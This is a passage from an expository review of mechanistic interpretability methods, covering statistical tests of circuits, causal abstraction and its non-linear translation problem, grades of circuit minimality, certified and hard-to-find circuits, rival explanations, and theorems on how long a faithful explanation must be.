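A score of 87% is hard to interpret without knowing what an arbitrary set of parts would score. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, also from 2024, provided that comparison. For each test, the researchers drew 100 random circuits, built from random paths through the network. A circuit passed the sufficiency test if they could be 95% confident that it was more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits.

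They tested four circuits others had found in language models. Two were from GPT-2 small. One was the name-task circuit, and the other completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Both beat random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. The other two circuits came from much smaller models. One repeats a pattern seen earlier in the text (induction), and the other predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. These beat random circuits containing 30% of the connections.

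The researchers also ran three stricter tests and included two compiled models as a check. For equivalence, the circuit and the whole model should outperform each other about equally often. For independence, the model's performance with the circuit removed should be statistically unrelated to its performance when intact. For minimality, cutting any connection in the circuit should have a larger effect than cutting one that the researchers had added at random.

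| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled models | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Name task | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail |

So the circuits in GPT-2 small are far better than chance but far from ideal. The researchers could cut about half of the connections in the later-year circuit, and about a fifth of those in the name-task circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no problem, and the researchers didn't measure how often it would miss one.

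In the removal tests, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out either GPT-2 circuit alone, which is very odd. This happened when the replacement values came from an altered sentence, but not when they were zeros. The researchers concluded that knockout damage alone isn't enough to judge a circuit.

Later work has taken up these tests but has not settled how strict they should be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat passing them as some evidence that an explanation matches the model's inner workings, but warn that the significance levels used in practice may be much too weak. Mahale's master's thesis, which used 50 prompts from two templates, shows how much a random comparison can change the interpretation of a result.

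Mahale picked six heads in GPT-2 small that seemed most important to the name task and reported 100% sufficiency but only 22% comprehensiveness. In the thesis, Mahale interprets this to mean that the six heads are enough for the task but not necessary, because the model has backups. Wang and colleagues had already found these backups.

But the results support only part of that interpretation. To calculate sufficiency, Mahale added up the heads' separate contributions instead of running the model with only those heads, so the 100% doesn't show that they could do the task alone. By the measure Mahale used to choose them, they account for 61.4% of the effect. Removing six random heads gave a comprehensiveness of 28.8%, higher than the chosen heads' 22%. The chosen heads' figure varied a lot between prompts, so the difference may be due to chance, but the removal test gives no evidence that they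 matter more than six random heads.

### Swapping internal values

Swapping values can distinguish the AB program from the AC program, which keeping or removing parts can't do because both programs need all of their checks. Swapping is based on causal abstraction, the idea that a network implements an algorithm if changing a value inside the network has the same effect as changing the corresponding value in the algorithm.

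To perform the test, a researcher runs the algorithm on one input, but replaces one of its intermediate values with the value it would have on a second input. The resulting output is the prediction. The researcher then makes the corresponding swap in the network and checks whether its output matches the prediction. The percentage of matches over many pairs of inputs is the interchange intervention accuracy. A high score is meant to show that the network contains the value and uses it as the algorithm does.

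Suppose someone thinks the AC program starts by checking whether a equals b. Take 1, 1, 0, 0 as the first input and 1, 0, 0, 0 as the second, then run each program on the first input with the result of its first check swapped for the result from the second. In the AB program, the swap changes the check from yes to no, so the answer also changes from yes to no. In the AC program, the first check is no for both inputs, so the answer stays yes. This mismatch reveals an error that comparing the programs' outputs could not. Swapping the result of the AC program's other check also fails to match the AB program if the second input is 0, 1, 0, 0.

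A network rarely stores a value like "a equals b" in a single neuron. A common method, distributed alignment search, therefore trains an alignment map, which converts a layer's activations into a new set of variables and back. The researcher chooses some of these variables to represent the value, swaps them, and converts the result back into activations. Training adjusts the map so that the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. Researchers usually restrict the map to linear ones, roughly rotations, because they assume that networks store each piece of information along certain directions.

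### When any translation is allowed

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test is trivial without such a restriction. The AC program illustrates the problem. Suppose the program first stores a, b, c and d. We can translate the stored values into four others: whether a equals b, followed by a, c and d. This loses no information, because b can be worked out from the first two.

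If the first input is 1, 1, 0, 1 and we replace its value for "a equals b" with the value from 1, 0, 0, 0, which is no, then both of the AB program's checks are no and the predicted output is yes. In the AC program, translating back gives 1, 0, 0, 1, and the program outputs yes, as predicted. The prediction is correct for every pair of inputs, so the AC program gets a perfect score for an algorithm it doesn't use, even though only the translation compares a with b.

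The theorem generalises this to any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

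Roughly, a swap can create combinations of values that no normal input produces, and the translation can map each of these to whatever activations give the desired output. The second assumption is essential because, once the AC program has made its checks and discarded its inputs, it no longer contains enough information to determine whether a equals b, so no translation could help. Sutter and colleagues show that untrained transformers almost surely meet this assumption, if one ignores rounding, and cite evidence that it holds approximately in practice.

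They also showed that training can find such translations. In one experiment, a small network had to solve a version of the a, b, c, d task in which each input was a list of four numbers. With linear translations, the match with the AB algorithm got much worse in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network did the comparisons. With a flexible translation, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the comparisons happened. Even on a network with random weights, the most flexible translation scored over 80%.

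The name-task experiments used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million weights. The algorithm being tested works out the order in which the two names appear and then chooses accordingly. Only models with at least 160 million weights learned the task, yet a flexible translation made the algorithm perfectly match untrained models of every size. Untrained models can't do the task, so the skill must have come from the translation.

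The theorem's guarantee doesn't always carry over to a particular experiment. For example, an algorithm that copies the first input and does everything else in one step scored about 50% with every kind of translation, which is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no task. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a translation network that was too small.

The theorem proves only that a translation exists. Sutter and colleagues agree that their construction is an extreme form of overfitting and isn't guaranteed to work on new inputs. In their experiments, however, untrained models still passed when the translation was scored on inputs held back from its training. A useful requirement that the translation generalise would therefore probably have to involve inputs of a noticeably different kind.

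Another reply is to keep the translation simple. In the largest Pythia model, linear translations came close to a perfect match only late in training, roughly when the model learned the task, which is how a meaningful test should behave. But networks seem to store some information non-linearly, so a linear test could miss an algorithm that is present. Researchers had the same argument about probes, small networks trained to read information out of a larger one, and never agreed on how complex a probe should be. They did propose controls, such as measuring how much a probe could memorise, and one group has applied that control to causal abstraction.

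Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that every method for interpreting a network commits its user to some theory of how networks store information, whether or not the user notices. On that view, no test is free of assumptions and the theorem doesn't invalidate causal abstraction, but a score means little unless the researcher also states which translations were allowed and why. The researcher should also report a score on an untrained network, for the same reason that a circuit's score should be reported with a random circuit's.

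### Auditing claims about a network's interior

Researchers have so many choices to make that two careful studies can disagree and nobody can tell which is right. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two teams that published contradictory accounts of how small networks had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group. A third study, in 2025, found that both accounts were partly correct, but that the teams' experimental methods had made their results impossible to compare.

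Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers could post failed replications, small counterexamples and criticisms, which now tend to get lost in chat servers and private messages. The most useful checks would become written guidelines, open to revision. They also propose recording which assumptions, experiments and earlier claims each new claim depends on, so that researchers could trace a result like Sutter and colleagues' to the findings it undermines. Lan and colleagues cite precedents in other fields, including the reporting rules that biologists adopted for experiments measuring gene activity.

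Lan and colleagues' first list of checks includes running the method on a random model or scrambled labels, testing unselected data and reporting the failures, and trying several sets of prompts. They call these checks well known and expect better ones to emerge. They also warn that a study could pass a checklist and seem more rigorous than it is. Their paper is a position paper and offers no evidence yet that such a system of checks would improve anything.

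Some audits would need no new platform. Mahale recommends that anyone who presents an explanation also report its comprehensiveness, and ran the random comparison that Lan and colleagues ask for. A table shows that six random heads scored 28.8%, but the abstract and conclusion omit this result while giving the 100% and the 22%.

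## Is there a single smallest explanation?

Two people could search the same image generator for the parts that produce the boat and find circuits that both pass the usual tests but have almost nothing in common. Size is a natural way to choose between them, but it can be measured in several ways, the smallest circuit is usually too hard to find, and several circuits may tie for smallest.

### Four grades of minimality

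Wang and colleagues' test asks whether each part of a circuit matters once some other parts are gone. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead compare a circuit with smaller circuits. They assume a test of faithfulness that a circuit either passes or fails, and they define four grades, from the weakest to the strongest:

- A faithful circuit is quasi-minimal if it has at least one part whose removal makes it unfaithful.
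- It is locally minimal if removing any single part makes it unfaithful.
- It is subset-minimal if removing any group of parts makes it unfaithful, so that no smaller faithful circuit lies inside it.
- It is cardinally minimal if no faithful circuit anywhere in the model has fewer parts.

Niels and Iván's circuit with the cancelling +1 and −1 nodes shows how local minimality differs from subset-minimality. If its other node outputs x, the circuit computes x + 1 − 1. It is locally minimal because removing any one node changes the total, but it isn't subset-minimal because removing both constants leaves the total at x. Hadad and colleagues prove the difference with ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, where ReLU(x) is x for positive inputs and zero otherwise. By adding more cancelling pairs, they get infinitely many networks on which a search that removes one part at a time stops too early.

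Another of their examples separates all four grades. Six gates read two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Gate v₁ outputs x₂. Gates v₂ and v₃ output x₁. Gates v₄ and v₅ output x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. Gate v₆ always outputs 0. The model combines the gates with XOR, so it outputs 1 if an odd number of them do. The two equal pairs cancel, so the output is always x₂.

If a faithful circuit has to output x₂ for all four possible inputs, 16 of the 64 subsets of gates are faithful. They divide up as follows:

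| Grade | Circuits that reach it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | 16 | all six gates |
| Locally minimal | 8 | v₁, v₂ and v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | 5 | v₂ and v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | 1 | v₁ |

The weakest grade excludes none of the faithful circuits, not even the whole model. If the score is the share of inputs answered correctly, the eight locally minimal circuits are also exactly the ones that meet Wang and colleagues' three standards. Because XOR behaves like a sum here, a faithful circuit and the model have the same total, and removing the same gates from both leaves their totals equal. All 16 circuits therefore count as complete, and the original minimality test rules out only the eight that contain v₆.

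The five subset-minimal circuits suggest different accounts of the model. One is the single gate v₁, which copies x₂. The other four pair v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅ and compute x₂ by comparing x₁ with x₁ XOR x₂. Only v₁ meets the strongest grade of minimality, but that is because the model has one gate that copies x₂. If it had three, the extra two would cancel, the output would stay the same, and there would be three smallest circuits.

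Preferring small circuits also conflicts with completeness. In the earlier example of two parallel chains, C₁ and C₂, only the two together met all three original standards. Yet removing any one part leaves the other chain working, so the pair isn't even quasi-minimal. C₁ and C₂ are each subset-minimal, but neither is complete.

### Circuits with a guarantee

Most search programs check faithfulness on a sample of inputs, and a slight change to an input may break the match. Hadad and colleagues replace the sample with neural network verification, software that proves a limit on a network's output for every input in a region. They join the network to a copy of the circuit so that both receive the same image, and ask the software to prove that

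‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ

for every image z in a small neighbourhood of the chosen images. Here f_C(z) and f_G(z) are the outputs of the circuit and the network, and δ is the largest difference allowed. The search starts with the whole network, tries to remove each part in turn, and makes a removal permanent only if the software certifies the result.

They ran this search on small vision networks of a kind common in verification research, and compared it with the same search using sampled images. In both versions, the missing parts were set to zero. The parts were neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other three datasets, which included GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs. The table gives averages over 100 circuits per dataset:

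| Dataset | Parts, sampled search | Parts, certified search | Sampled circuits faithful across the whole region | Time, sampled search | Time, certified search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 50 min |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 10 min |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 3 min |

All the certified circuits were faithful across the region because the search rejected any that were not. The more informative results are that most of the sampled circuits failed and that fixing this took only about one to three extra parts. In a second experiment, Hadad and colleagues required circuits to stay faithful whatever values the missing parts took, within the range those parts reach on nearby images. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by replacing missing parts with zeros or averages met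 this requirement. On MNIST, the certified circuits were smaller, averaging 17 neurons compared with 19 or 20.

A certified circuit isn't necessarily minimal. One pass of removals always ends at a subset-minimal circuit if the test of faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The test isn't monotonic for x + 1 − 1 when zeros replace the missing parts, since x is faithful but x + 1 is not. Hadad and colleagues prove that requiring both guarantees makes the test monotonic, provided that the missing parts range over at least as many images as the inputs do. The proof also assumes that values taken from different images always combine into a state the network could reach by itself. This assumption is demanding, since even two units that always carry the same value, like the two ReLU units above, break it.

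A monotonic test also offers a way to find the smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues call a group of parts a blocking set if no faithful circuit can leave out the whole group. Every faithful circuit therefore contains at least one part from each blocking set, and the smallest collection that does so is a cardinally minimal circuit. Their program listed only blocking sets of up to three parts, which is enough to prove a minimum size for faithful circuits. In some runs the search had found a circuit of exactly that size, so they knew that no faithful circuit was smaller, though there could be others of the same size.

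Current verification software can't handle the largest models and still has major difficulty with transformers, so nobody can yet certify a circuit for a boat in a modern image generator.

### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

Checking 64 subsets of gates takes a few minutes by hand, but 100 neurons have about 10³⁰ subsets. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether any method could avoid this kind of search. They studied multilayer perceptrons, which consist of plain layers of neurons and also occur inside transformers. Their basic problem is to find a circuit in a given network that stays within a size limit and produces the network's output on one given input by itself.

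This problem has been proved NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit is quick, but a method that always found one quickly would also give quick solutions to thousands of other hard problems. Nobody has found a quick method for any of them, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class that researchers believe is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit may mean going through all the inputs.

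Finding the smallest faithful circuit remains hard even for shallow networks and small circuits, and no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. Counting the faithful circuits is also hard, so for a large network nobody can expect to find out how many other faithful circuits there are.

Quasi-minimal circuits are the exception because they are easy to find. If neurons are removed one by one in a fixed order, the network works at the start and fails once all are gone, so at some point removing one more makes it fail. Halving the range at each test finds such a point in about 20 tests for a million neurons. The circuit left just before that point contains one neuron it needs and possibly many it doesn't. Adolfi and colleagues think this accounts for some of the disappointing results in the field. Programs that remove one component at a time, as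 in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, run fast enough to be practical, so they are unlikely to be solving the hard problem, but they are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits.

These worst-case results rule out a method that is fast on every network, but trained networks may be easier. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but say the evidence so far is against it. They also leave open how hard it is to find a subset-minimal circuit when there is no size limit. Hadad and colleagues' theorem partly answers this question. If the test is monotonic, finding one takes only one check per part, though each check may be slow.

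### Many explanations of the same network

If a network is small enough, one can list the candidate explanations. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes how Méloux and colleagues did this in 2025 with networks trained on toy tasks. Each explanation consisted of an algorithm and a claim about where in the network it runs. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit allowed several interpretations, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also lists the result that several algorithms can be causally aligned with one network, which means that each passes the swapping tests of causal abstraction.

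Choosing the sparsest circuit can't remove all of these alternatives. Sizes can tie, as with the three copies of x₂, and size doesn't affect how someone interprets the chosen circuit. Suppose one hidden unit is on when input a is 1, another is on when b is 1, a third is on when either of the first two is, and the output is 1 when the third is on. If "on" means yes, the third unit computes an OR. If "off" means yes, the first two units represent "not a" and "not b", the third computes an AND, and the output negates the result. Both readings are right for every input, and no swap can distinguish them, because they attach different labels to the same values. v₁ and the pair v₂ and v₄ are different gates with different inputs, so they can't be called one explanation in two notations, as these two readings might be.

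Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar outside toy networks, in GPT-2 on the name task. They looked for circuits that still work when every other connection is set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. Two of the resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each under 4% of the total, and shared only 96. Both always gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. As the researchers collected 20 such circuits, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking. The search also found a circuit with just three connections, and when any one of those three was removed, it still found another good circuit.

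Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one of many valid realisations of the task. They also argue that these alternatives, unlike the backup heads, coexist in normal operation.

Their results support the first conclusion better than the second. Removing the first circuit from GPT-2 leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about chance. If the two circuits were independent mechanisms, the model should survive the loss of either, as it does with C₁ and C₂. The 96 shared connections may be vital, or the rest of the network may interfere when it isn't switched off. The overlap is also about twice what chance would give, since two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 connections.

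The three-connection circuit suggests that the accuracy test was too easy. A circuit could pass it just by lowering the probability of each name according to how often it had appeared, without finding the names, discarding one and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues' score, which measures how strongly the model prefers the right name, is a stricter test.

### Accepting several, or choosing between them

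One response is to accept that there are several explanations, as Chen, Jin and colleagues do. Woodward's account makes this less worrying, because an explanation must be a true description of what the output depends on, and true descriptions can't conflict. But explanations of the same network sometimes do conflict, such as the two accounts of how networks combine the elements of a group, and then at least one must be partly wrong.

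A second response is to add tests. This can help, and certification ruled out more than half of the sampled circuits on every dataset. But in the six-gate model, more inputs or more knockouts of the original kind would not separate the eight circuits that pass, because all eight match the model under every such test. Different tests can also give conflicting results. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports completely different verdicts on the same neurons depending on whether they were set to zero or given values from other inputs.

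*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) offers a third response to the conflicting accounts of group networks. It proposes judging explanations by virtues that philosophers of science have long used to choose between theories. An explanation qualifies only if it describes a step-by-step causal process among real parts of the network and makes predictions that could fail. The virtues then help to rank those that qualify.

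Accuracy is the probability that an explanation gives to the data already observed, and fruitfulness is the probability it gives to new data. Co-explanation measures how much better an explanation does with several observations together than with each one separately:

log [ P(x₁, x₂, … | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E) × …) ]

Suppose that two pictures made from the same seed both contain a boat, and that an explanation traces boats to something found in half of all seeds. The explanation gives each boat a probability of ½ and the two together a probability of ½, which is twice the ¼ they would have if they were independent. Its score is the logarithm of that ratio, log 2. An explanation that treats the pictures as unrelated scores log 1, or zero. Unification is this score averaged over the data that might have turned up. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit improves its accuracy by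 more than the edit adds to its complexity. It is nomological if it appeals to general laws, as Hempel required.

An explanation's simplicity can be measured by the number of things it mentions, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that would generate it. These measures may rank explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that it is often unclear what to count. For example, a circuit of 26 heads is far smaller than one of 1,158 connections if each head counts as one thing, but each head contains many weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer description length, and report that using it instead of a count made the features found by sparse autoencoders unique.

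They judge that circuits do well on accuracy and badly on unification, because researchers usually study one task at a time and have no laws about which circuits to expect. The criticism seems fair, and unification may also be the most promising way to choose between rival circuits. Two circuits that score equally on the name task may differ a lot on other tasks, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites growing evidence that models reuse the same components for different tasks.

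Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim that simplicity is a sign of truth is harder to justify. In the six-gate model, simplicity favours the explanation that v₁ produces the answer while v₂ to v₅ cancel out. But it is just as correct to say that v₂ and v₄ produce the answer while v₁, v₃ and v₅ cancel out, since those three also combine to 0. The model performs one sum, and the two explanations group its terms differently, so choosing v₁ makes the explanation shorter but no truer.

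### Is the question too loose?

Much of the disagreement goes away when the question is more precise. "Which gates are enough to output x₂?" has five subset-minimal answers. "Which gates would each change the output if knocked out alone?" has one answer for each input. If both inputs are 1, the answer is v₁, v₂ and v₃, because the other gates are already at zero. For the parallel chains, "What is enough?" has two answers, C₁ and C₂. Giving both answers the question completely, and disagreement arises when someone insists on choosing one.

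A question about a whole task can also combine several questions. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows that averaging over examples can merge different mechanisms into one circuit, and proposes grouping the examples before searching. In Llama-3.1-8B, one circuit found for three-operand problems also worked for two-operand problems, but the circuit found for two-operand problems worked only for those. Two researchers using different mixtures of examples could easily get different circuits without either making a mistake.

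The size of the components also matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined five language models and found that circuits built from large components were consistent between examples of a task but not specific to it, because they consisted largely of the same MLP layers. Circuits built from single neurons were specific to the task but varied between its examples. The phrase "the circuit" is therefore ambiguous unless the component size is specified.

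Greater precision won't always leave a single explanation, because some networks have several mechanisms for the same behavior. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work on Llama-2 7B in which several circuits wrote the same answer at the same time. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of chosen groups of neurons in language models from three families, and found that alternative circuits were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence was high. When several mechanisms act at once and each would be enough, the correct explanation includes all of them, just as it would include both stones if two hit a window together, each hard enough to break it.

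## Can a short explanation be fully faithful?

The full description of an image generator passes every test of faithfulness, but nobody can read it, and every explanation people can read leaves something out. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) proves that this is partly unavoidable, because if a model performs well on a complex task, any explanation that captures its behaviour completely has to be long. How much follows from the theorem depends on how the paper defines "complex", "well" and "completely".

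### Three definitions

Suzuki and Wang measure complexity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given output. The string "01" repeated a million times has two million characters, but its complexity is low because a one-line program prints it. There are too few short programs for most strings to have one. Among strings of a given length, fewer than one in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Switching to another programming language changes the complexity of any string by at most a fixed amount. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so it is useful in proofs but not for measuring actual outputs. The theorem uses a conditional version, C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that produces the output y when given the prompt x.

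The theorem uses perplexity to measure performance. Perplexity is 1/Q(y|x), where Q(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct output y for input x, so lower is better. If that probability is 1/8, the perplexity is 8 and its logarithm is 3 bits. People who work on language models usually average this over tokens, but the theorem uses the figure for the whole output.

A completely faithful explanation is a text from which a program, fixed in advance, can compute the probability of every possible output to any precision. Fixing the program in advance rules out serial numbers, which could identify a model without describing it. The definition covers only behaviour, so a description of the AB program would be completely faithful to the AC program. Suzuki and Wang point out that the theorem also applies to the network's interior if its internal values count as part of the output.

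### The inequality

Given a completely faithful explanation e of how a model responds to the prompt x, we can build a program that prints the correct output y. The program computes the probabilities of the possible outputs from e and lays the outputs end to end along a line from 0 to 1, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. It then reads a code word, a binary number that picks out the stretch belonging to y. Shorter stretches need more digits, so the code word takes about −log Q(y|x) bits, which is the log perplexity.

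The program therefore consists of the explanation, the code word and some fixed machinery. It can't be shorter than the shortest program that does the same job, so

−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Here |e| is the number of characters in the explanation and L is the most bits that any character takes. The term with the 2 accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends. The constant c depends on the programming language and on the program that interprets explanations, but not on the model, the prompt or the output. Averaging both sides over prompts and their correct outputs gives the inequality for a whole task. Apart from the small terms, log perplexity plus explanation length is at least the complexity of the correct outputs.

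For example, suppose that a prompt contains a million yes-or-no questions whose answers follow no pattern. Even with the questions supplied, the shortest program for the answers is about a million bits long. This table shows the minimum length of a completely faithful explanation, ignoring the small terms and counting 8 bits to a character and 3,000 characters to a page:

| Probability the model gives each right answer | Log perplexity (bits) | Minimum explanation (bits) | Pages |
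|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 152,000 | 848,000 | 35 |
| 0.99 | 14,500 | 985,500 | 41 |
| 1 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 42 |

One line is enough to explain a model that guesses, but a complete explanation of a model that knows the answers has to be longer. Anyone could extract the answers from such an explanation, and the answers can't be stated briefly.

So four things can't all hold at once: a complex environment, good performance, a short explanation and complete faithfulness. In slides for a talk on the paper, Suzuki and Wang give an example of giving up each of the first three. If the task is only to repeat the prompt, "it repeats the prompt" is a complete explanation of a perfect model. A model that replies "I am an AI" to everything is just as easy to explain, but useless. Giving up a short explanation means providing the source code and weights instead. Suzuki and Wang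 think most applications need the first three, and so must give up complete faithfulness. They recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and they want regulators to assume that explanations will be incomplete.

### Eight million pages

Twelve billion weights at 16 bits each take up 24 gigabytes, or about eight million pages at one character per byte. Suzuki and Wang cite an average reading speed of 238 words a minute. At that speed, someone reading day and night would need more than 40 years to finish.

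The 24-gigabyte description is faithful, but it hasn't been proven to be the shortest possible. The theorem gives a much smaller minimum for any single picture. Log perplexity is never negative, so this minimum can't exceed the complexity of the correct output by more than the small terms. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes up about 3 megabytes, and a program can always print it by containing a copy. So the theorem can't show that explaining the model's response to a prompt for such a picture takes more than about 3 megabytes, and the true minimum may be far lower.

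It may even be close to zero, because good performance in the theorem means low perplexity, and even the best possible model can have high perplexity. Suppose the task is to produce a million coin flips, with every sequence equally likely. A typical correct output has a complexity of about a million bits, so the environment counts as complex. The best possible model gives every sequence the same probability, and "each flip is heads or tails with equal chance" explains it completely. The inequality still holds, but only because the log perplexity is also a million bits, which is bad performance by the theorem's standard.

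Suzuki and Wang discuss this problem in an appendix. If one replaces the complexity of the outputs with their entropy, roughly the amount of chance in them, the inequality does not limit the explanation's length. They answer that complexity can exceed entropy by any amount. They construct a case with a single correct output that is certain but has no short program, much like the answers to the million questions.

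In a picture, the exact ripples on a lake are more like coin flips, while what a horse looks like is more like a list of answers. Only the second kind of complexity makes a complete explanation long, and nobody can calculate how much of it there is. Suzuki and Wang instead argue from history. Computers wrote poor text until large language models arrived, which suggests that no short program writes well. The argument is reasonable but not a proof, and they themselves call the claim a hypothesis. Their paper dates from May 2026 and seems to have drawn no published reply so far.

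### One picture, one contrast

Even for a single prompt, the theorem requires an explanation to give the probability of every picture the model could produce. Explaining why this picture has a boat rather than open water requires much less. If we record only whether a picture has a boat, the output is one bit, which a tiny program can print, so the theorem's minimum length no longer applies. In the two-value model, "it ended above zero because it started above zero" is short and exactly true. It doesn't let anyone compute the other outputs, but the question doesn't require them.

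That makes short, faithful answers possible but doesn't guarantee them. Whether a boat appears could depend on thousands of small influences that can't be summarized, the possibility that worried Lillicrap and Kording.

A completely faithful explanation must also include details that hardly anyone would want. In another appendix, Suzuki and Wang start with a simple distribution of outputs and slightly change the probabilities of two of them, one of which has no short program. Anyone who could compute the new probabilities exactly could search for the change and so recover that output. The new distribution therefore has no short complete description, however small the change is. The old description is still almost perfectly accurate, so an explanation can evidently fall short of complete faithfulness by a huge number of bits and still get nearly everything right.

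It would be more useful to know how much accuracy each extra page buys. Suzuki and Wang leave partly faithful explanations to future work, but Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, had already treated explanation as a form of compression with errors. For a model f, Rao defines

ε(k) = the smallest error of any function g with Kolmogorov complexity at most k

The error of an explanation g is its distance from f, either on average or in the worst case. As k grows, ε(k) never rises, and it reaches zero when k equals the model's complexity. Rao's first theorem, that any much simpler explanation must differ from the model somewhere, is nearly true by definition. If a shorter program matched the model on every input, the model's complexity would be lower than we supposed.

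Rao finds that, for functions without sudden jumps, the length an explanation needs grows exponentially with the number of input values but only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. Improving accuracy therefore adds less length than covering more input values. Rao also finds that explanations can be much shorter if they only have to hold near one input. Both results are reasons to ask about one picture at a time.

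### Does an explanation have to be short?

The theorem limits length, and Suzuki and Wang connect length with understanding by arguing that people can't understand a text that is too long to read or remember. They claim only that shortness is necessary for understanding, and it is clearly not sufficient. A few lines of code and a seed can reproduce an untrained network's 24 gigabytes of random weights, so they describe the network completely, but someone who reads them still can't tell what it will do with a particular prompt.

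Even the claim that an explanation must be short seems too strong. Suzuki and Wang measure human memory by the record for reciting digits of pi, which is 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits. The answers to the million questions take up about four times as much, but nobody has to memorise an answer sheet to look something up in it. People use encyclopedias and legal codes without reading them in full. An explanation of an image generator could have a page on what the model does overall, chapters on kinds of scene, and details underneath. The theorem sets a minimum length only for the whole explanation, and somebody with a question about boats would need just the first page and a few others.

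Suzuki and Wang consider a related objection, that a long text may be easy to understand because it is regular. They reply that a regular text has a short equivalent, which the theorem would also exclude. This is true of "01" repeated a million times, but an encyclopedia is useful because of how it is organised, and no short text could replace it. A printout of the weights lacks that organisation, so a reader could not answer a question by turning to a single page.

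*Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* defines an interpretable system as one that the relevant people can understand. By that definition, an explanation's length matters only if it makes the system harder for them to understand, and what they already know also matters. If the reader has the answers to the million questions, "it gives each right answer a probability of 0.99" is a complete explanation. The constant c in the theorem accounts for this, since it falls by a million bits or more when the interpreting program contains the answers. People know a great deal about horses and lakes, so an explanation written for them can leave out much that a computer would need.

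Length is a more serious problem for anyone who wants assurance about everything a model might do, because then no page can be skipped.

### Proofs about a small transformer

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured what understanding contributes to that kind of assurance. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies whatever it attends to.

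Gross and colleagues then wrote 102 computer-assisted strategies for proving that a model's accuracy is at least some figure. They measured a proof's length by the arithmetic needed to carry it out. They also counted its unexplained dimensions, the values that somebody would still have to look up in the model if the explanation's general structure were right. These are the averages for three of the strategies:

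| What the proof uses | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it runs every input | 140 trillion | 1 billion | 99.9% |
| The model's division into separate paths | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Also, how attention depends on a number's size | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |

The second proof saves work because attention takes a weighted average. If the model is right on every simpler input made from the largest number, the last number and one of the others, it must be right on the original input too. The third proof saves even more work by grouping all sufficiently small numbers and assuming the worst case among them.

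Understanding the mechanism made the proof about 70 million times shorter, but the accuracy it guaranteed fell from 99.9% to 70.2%. The models were as accurate as before. The guarantee fell because the explanation leaves parts of the model out, and a proof must allow for each of those parts doing as much harm as it could. An ordinary knockout is a much less strict test. When Gross and colleagues set to zero the part of the attention calculation that depends on a number's position, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%, so ignoring position looks harmless.

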